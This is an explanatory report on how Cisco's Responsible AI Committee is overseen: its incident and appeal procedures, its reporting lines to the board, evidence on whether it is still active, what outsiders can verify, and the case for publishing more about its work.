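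Cisco also publishes no deadline for analysing an AI incident, fixing it or replying to the person who reported it. Even for security flaws, it guarantees no "particular level of response", though PSIRT agrees with the reporter how often to send updates.

Cisco has not published a way to appeal if it rejects a report or if the fix does not work. In its 2022 principles, Cisco wrote that customers and users could "let us know when they disagree with decisions" involving AI. This statement did not give them a right of appeal, and Cisco removed it in 2024. A dissatisfied customer could add to the original EthicsLine report, but Cisco does not promise that anyone new would look at it.

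The response protocols that Cisco added to its Secure Development Lifecycle may contain more detailed rules, but Cisco has not published the protocols as a separate document. In December 2026, the *Resources* list in Cisco's Trust Center still included the data breach framework and the vulnerability policy, but no procedure for AI incidents.

Cisco has not publicly identified any AI incident that went through this process. The closest thing to a published case is the virtual backgrounds fault, but Cisco corrected it before release.

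## Who oversees the committee and what outsiders can check

Cisco has not described a reporting line from the Responsible AI Committee to the company's board. A separate committee of directors has responsibilities that include AI governance, and it may see some of the work of the executives on the Responsible AI Committee. Outsiders can check a few of Cisco's claims about its AI products, but almost nothing about the Responsible AI Committee.

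### The bodies around the committee

Cisco set up the Human Rights Advisory Committee in 2020, before it had an AI committee. Senior leaders from across the business sit on it and advise the specialists on Cisco's Business and Human Rights team. According to Cisco, that team reports up through the chief legal officer and regularly updates members of the Executive Leadership Team.

The chief legal officer also oversees the privacy organisation. So three of the eight functions named on the AI committee's 2024 membership list (privacy, human rights and legal) probably report to the same executive. This would give the chief legal officer a lot of influence over the committee, whoever chairs it. It could also weaken the committee, since many of the members most likely to object to a product would have the same boss.

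In fiscal 2023 Cisco created a board committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, whose subjects included human rights. It is now called the Public Policy Committee. It met four times in fiscal 2025, and its remit included "AI governance and policy", according to Cisco's October 2025 proxy statement (Cisco, 2025). Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, joined the committee in August 2025. Weil would know far more about AI than most directors, but OpenAI could have an interest in some of the matters discussed, because Cisco has used one of its models in its contact centre software. Cisco counts every director except its chief executive as independent.

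Two other bodies could pass AI matters up to Cisco's top leadership. One is the Responsible Business Steering Committee, a group of senior leaders that oversees Cisco's social and environmental initiatives. It reports to the Executive Leadership Team and, "as appropriate", to the board, according to Cisco's *Strategy, Governance, and Risk Management*. Cisco's annual Purpose Report covers responsible AI, so the steering committee presumably hears something about the subject.

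The other route to the board is the enterprise risk programme, which covers risks of every kind. Cisco's internal auditors assess the company's risks each year, and the chair of the programme's operating committee reports regularly to the board. A serious AI risk could reach the directors this way without passing through the AI committee.

### What the board hears about AI

Cisco's board adopted a new charter for its Public Policy Committee on 28 May 2026. Under the *Charter of the Public Policy Committee* (2026), the directors discuss with management Cisco's policies and programmes on public policy matters, including trade, supply chain, digital sovereignty and "artificial intelligence governance". The charter does not mention the Responsible AI Committee.

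In the charter, "artificial intelligence governance" could mean Cisco's own controls on AI or its position on how governments should regulate AI. The charter covers outside laws and trends in a separate item, which suggests that the phrase includes at least some of Cisco's own practices. But the item containing the phrase is limited to programmes "relating to public policy matters", which may not include the review of a product such as a meeting assistant.

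The charter also leaves out overseeing human rights risks and reviewing the Purpose Report, two duties that Cisco has given the committee elsewhere. In its fiscal 2025 Purpose Report, Cisco wrote that the directors received periodic reports on human rights work. They may still receive them, since the charter allows the committee to take on other activities it or the board considers appropriate. If they don't, the AI committee has lost one of its more likely indirect routes to the board.

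The reporting line for cybersecurity is much clearer. According to Cisco's proxy statement, the Chief Security and Trust Officer reports to the board's Audit Committee at least four times a year and gives it at least two live presentations. Cisco has not published an equivalent description of reporting on AI. An insecure AI product might come up in the cybersecurity reports, but a secure one that treats people unfairly probably would not.

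### Whether the committee is still active

The committee probably still exists, though there is no public evidence of a recent meeting or decision. Cisco's responsible AI page, as it appeared in September 2026, refers to the committee in the present tense, but some of the page's text is probably several years old. In August 2026, Cisco's *How Responsible AI Is Changing the Way Organizations Assess Humanitarian Needs* linked to the Responsible AI Framework as the company's current approach. The framework provides for what Cisco calls "leadership oversight through a Responsible AI Committee". Both suggest that Cisco has not withdrawn the arrangement, but Cisco could have published them without checking whether the executives still meet.

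Cisco's fiscal 2025 Purpose Report has a full-page feature on responsible AI that describes the principles, the framework and the AI impact assessment but does not name the committee. The report's pages on human rights mention an "AI Governance program", also without naming the committee. The work may have moved to permanent staff, leaving the executives with a smaller role. But the feature is short and links to the framework, so Cisco may simply have left out the details.

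The committee is also missing from Cisco's public overview of how it governs its social and environmental work. This is only weak evidence that the committee is no longer active, because the overview also omits the Human Rights Advisory Committee, which Cisco describes elsewhere in the present tense.

The Purpose Report for fiscal 2026, which ended in July, may give a better indication. Cisco was still promoting the previous report in January 2026, when it released a letter from that report (included in CSRwire's *AI Workforce Consortium* listing), so the next one may not come out until early 2027.

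### What outsiders can check for themselves

The most useful public documents are the AI Transparency Notes for Webex. Cisco says its Collaboration business, which makes Webex, publishes one for every model used in its generally available features. A customer can check this by choosing a feature and looking for its note on Cisco's Trust Portal.

The notes name the model behind a feature and the company that supplies it, and they answer common questions about data, fairness and testing. For models that Cisco buys, some answers only refer the reader to the supplier, as in the text summarisation note. The notes help a buyer learn whom to ask, but they don't show how well the feature performs for the buyer's own staff.

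The promise of a note for every model covers only the Collaboration business, not Cisco's security products, its Meraki cameras or the AI tools its employees use. Cisco also publishes Offer Disclosures, which describe how its products collect, use and store data. Neither type of document is designed to show whether a feature went to the committee or what the assessors found wrong with it.

Outside organisations have added little information about the committee. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), a non-profit that tracks companies' human rights conduct, included Cisco in an index of US companies' commitments. For each topic, the index quotes a published policy or records "No evidence". Under responsible AI, it quotes the introduction to Cisco's principles but does not mention the framework or the committee.

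The index is a reliable record of what Cisco had promised by July 2025. It does not test whether Cisco kept those promises or whether the company's statements are accurate. For instance, it repeats Cisco's doubtful claim to have built human rights principles into AI design in 2018.

The 2024 study by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership has a different weakness, because it relies on what companies said about themselves. The Centre is also not fully independent of Cisco, which lists it as an industry forum in which the company participates.

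Cisco pays for independent checks on some of its claims. In its fiscal 2025 Purpose Report, Cisco said that an outside firm had reviewed part of its greenhouse gas data and that reviews of its remaining emissions, waste and water figures would follow. It did not list its AI claims among the material reviewed. Cisco's proxy statement says that the Purpose Report is not part of the company's filings with the US securities regulator. Investors therefore have less assurance about the AI claims than about the company's accounts, which outside auditors examine.

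### How the committee compares with an ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five questions for a company creating such a board: what it is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it needs. The paper offers options and sets no minimum standard, but its questions are a good way to find out how much Cisco has explained.

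Cisco is clearest about the committee's responsibilities, because it has published a list of them. The list does not include deciding whether a product is ready for release.

The committee is an internal group of managers with no separate legal existence. Because its members are executives, they can see confidential plans and instruct the people who have to carry them out, but this also makes the committee less independent. A member who blocks a profitable product may have to explain the decision to a superior whose targets depend on that product, and Cisco does not describe any protection for members in that position.

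The committee's membership list covers a good range of departments, but all of them are internal to Cisco. Cisco could consult outsiders without making them members. It already uses independent experts in its human rights due diligence, which a new product launch can trigger, but it has not said whether the AI committee ever consults them.

Cisco has not disclosed whether the committee's members vote, whether one member can block a proposal, or whether a business unit can go ahead against their advice. This is the most serious gap, because a committee that cannot stop a proposal can only try to persuade, however good its members are.

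Cisco has also not said what staff, budget or access to information the committee has. The trained assessors and the AI Governance Team presumably prepare its cases. If so, the executives on the committee depend on the staff they oversee to tell them what has gone wrong, unless they can also make their own enquiries. The board's Public Policy Committee can do so, because its charter gives directors full access to company personnel and lets them hire outside experts without management's approval.

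### What is missing, and whether Cisco should publish it

Cisco already publishes several of the missing facts for other parts of the company:

| Missing from Cisco's accounts of the committee | Closest thing Cisco publishes |
|---|---|
| Names of the chair and members | Names of the directors on each board committee |
| Charter | Charter of the Public Policy Committee |
| Number of meetings | Four meetings of the Public Policy Committee in fiscal 2025 |
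| Regular count of AI impact assessments | A single figure, more than 275 in fiscal 2024 |
| Number of uses referred to the committee | None |
| Number of uses refused or changed | None, though Cisco says it declined to let Meraki cameras identify people |
| Number and type of AI incidents | 1,748 contacts with the Ethics Office in fiscal 2025, 43% of them allegations of misconduct |
| Outside audit of the committee's work | A 2022 outside assessment of the internal audit function |

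The first three comparisons are a little unfair, because a listed company has to disclose a good deal about its directors but doesn't have to do the same for a management committee. The ethics figures are a better comparison because Cisco chooses to publish them, which shows that it can report the number of sensitive complaints without exposing the people who made them.

Cisco has good reasons to keep some of the committee's work private. Business units bring it unreleased products that competitors would want to know about. Executives may speak less openly if they expect their doubts to be published or used in a lawsuit. A published incident report could identify the person who complained or show an attacker how to exploit a weakness.

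Publishing names also carries a risk. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside AI advisory council about a week after announcing it, following protests over its membership. Cisco's committee members are employees, and some might be reluctant to serve if they were personally criticized for every unpopular product.

The main argument for disclosure is that some people have no other way to get the information. A large customer can question Cisco before signing a contract, but a job applicant or a passer-by on camera cannot, even though the committee exists partly to consider how AI affects people like them. Openness can also give members some leverage. Nine members of an outside ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for armed drones, and the public learned of the dispute because they spoke about it openly. If a Cisco executive left the committee in protest,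 nobody outside the company would know that the executive had been a member.

The arguments for keeping individual cases secret are strong, but they are much weaker for a charter, the chair's name or a yearly count. The count would need some explanation, because a year without refusals could mean that the committee approves everything or that teams fix their proposals before the executives see them. Publishing the number of uses changed after review, with one or two anonymised examples, would help outsiders tell which.

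Stockholders could also use Cisco's annual meeting to ask which director or board committee hears from the Responsible AI Committee, and how often. Cisco will hold the meeting online on 15 December 2026 (Cisco, 2026). At the previous year's meeting, stockholders could submit questions in advance or during the event.
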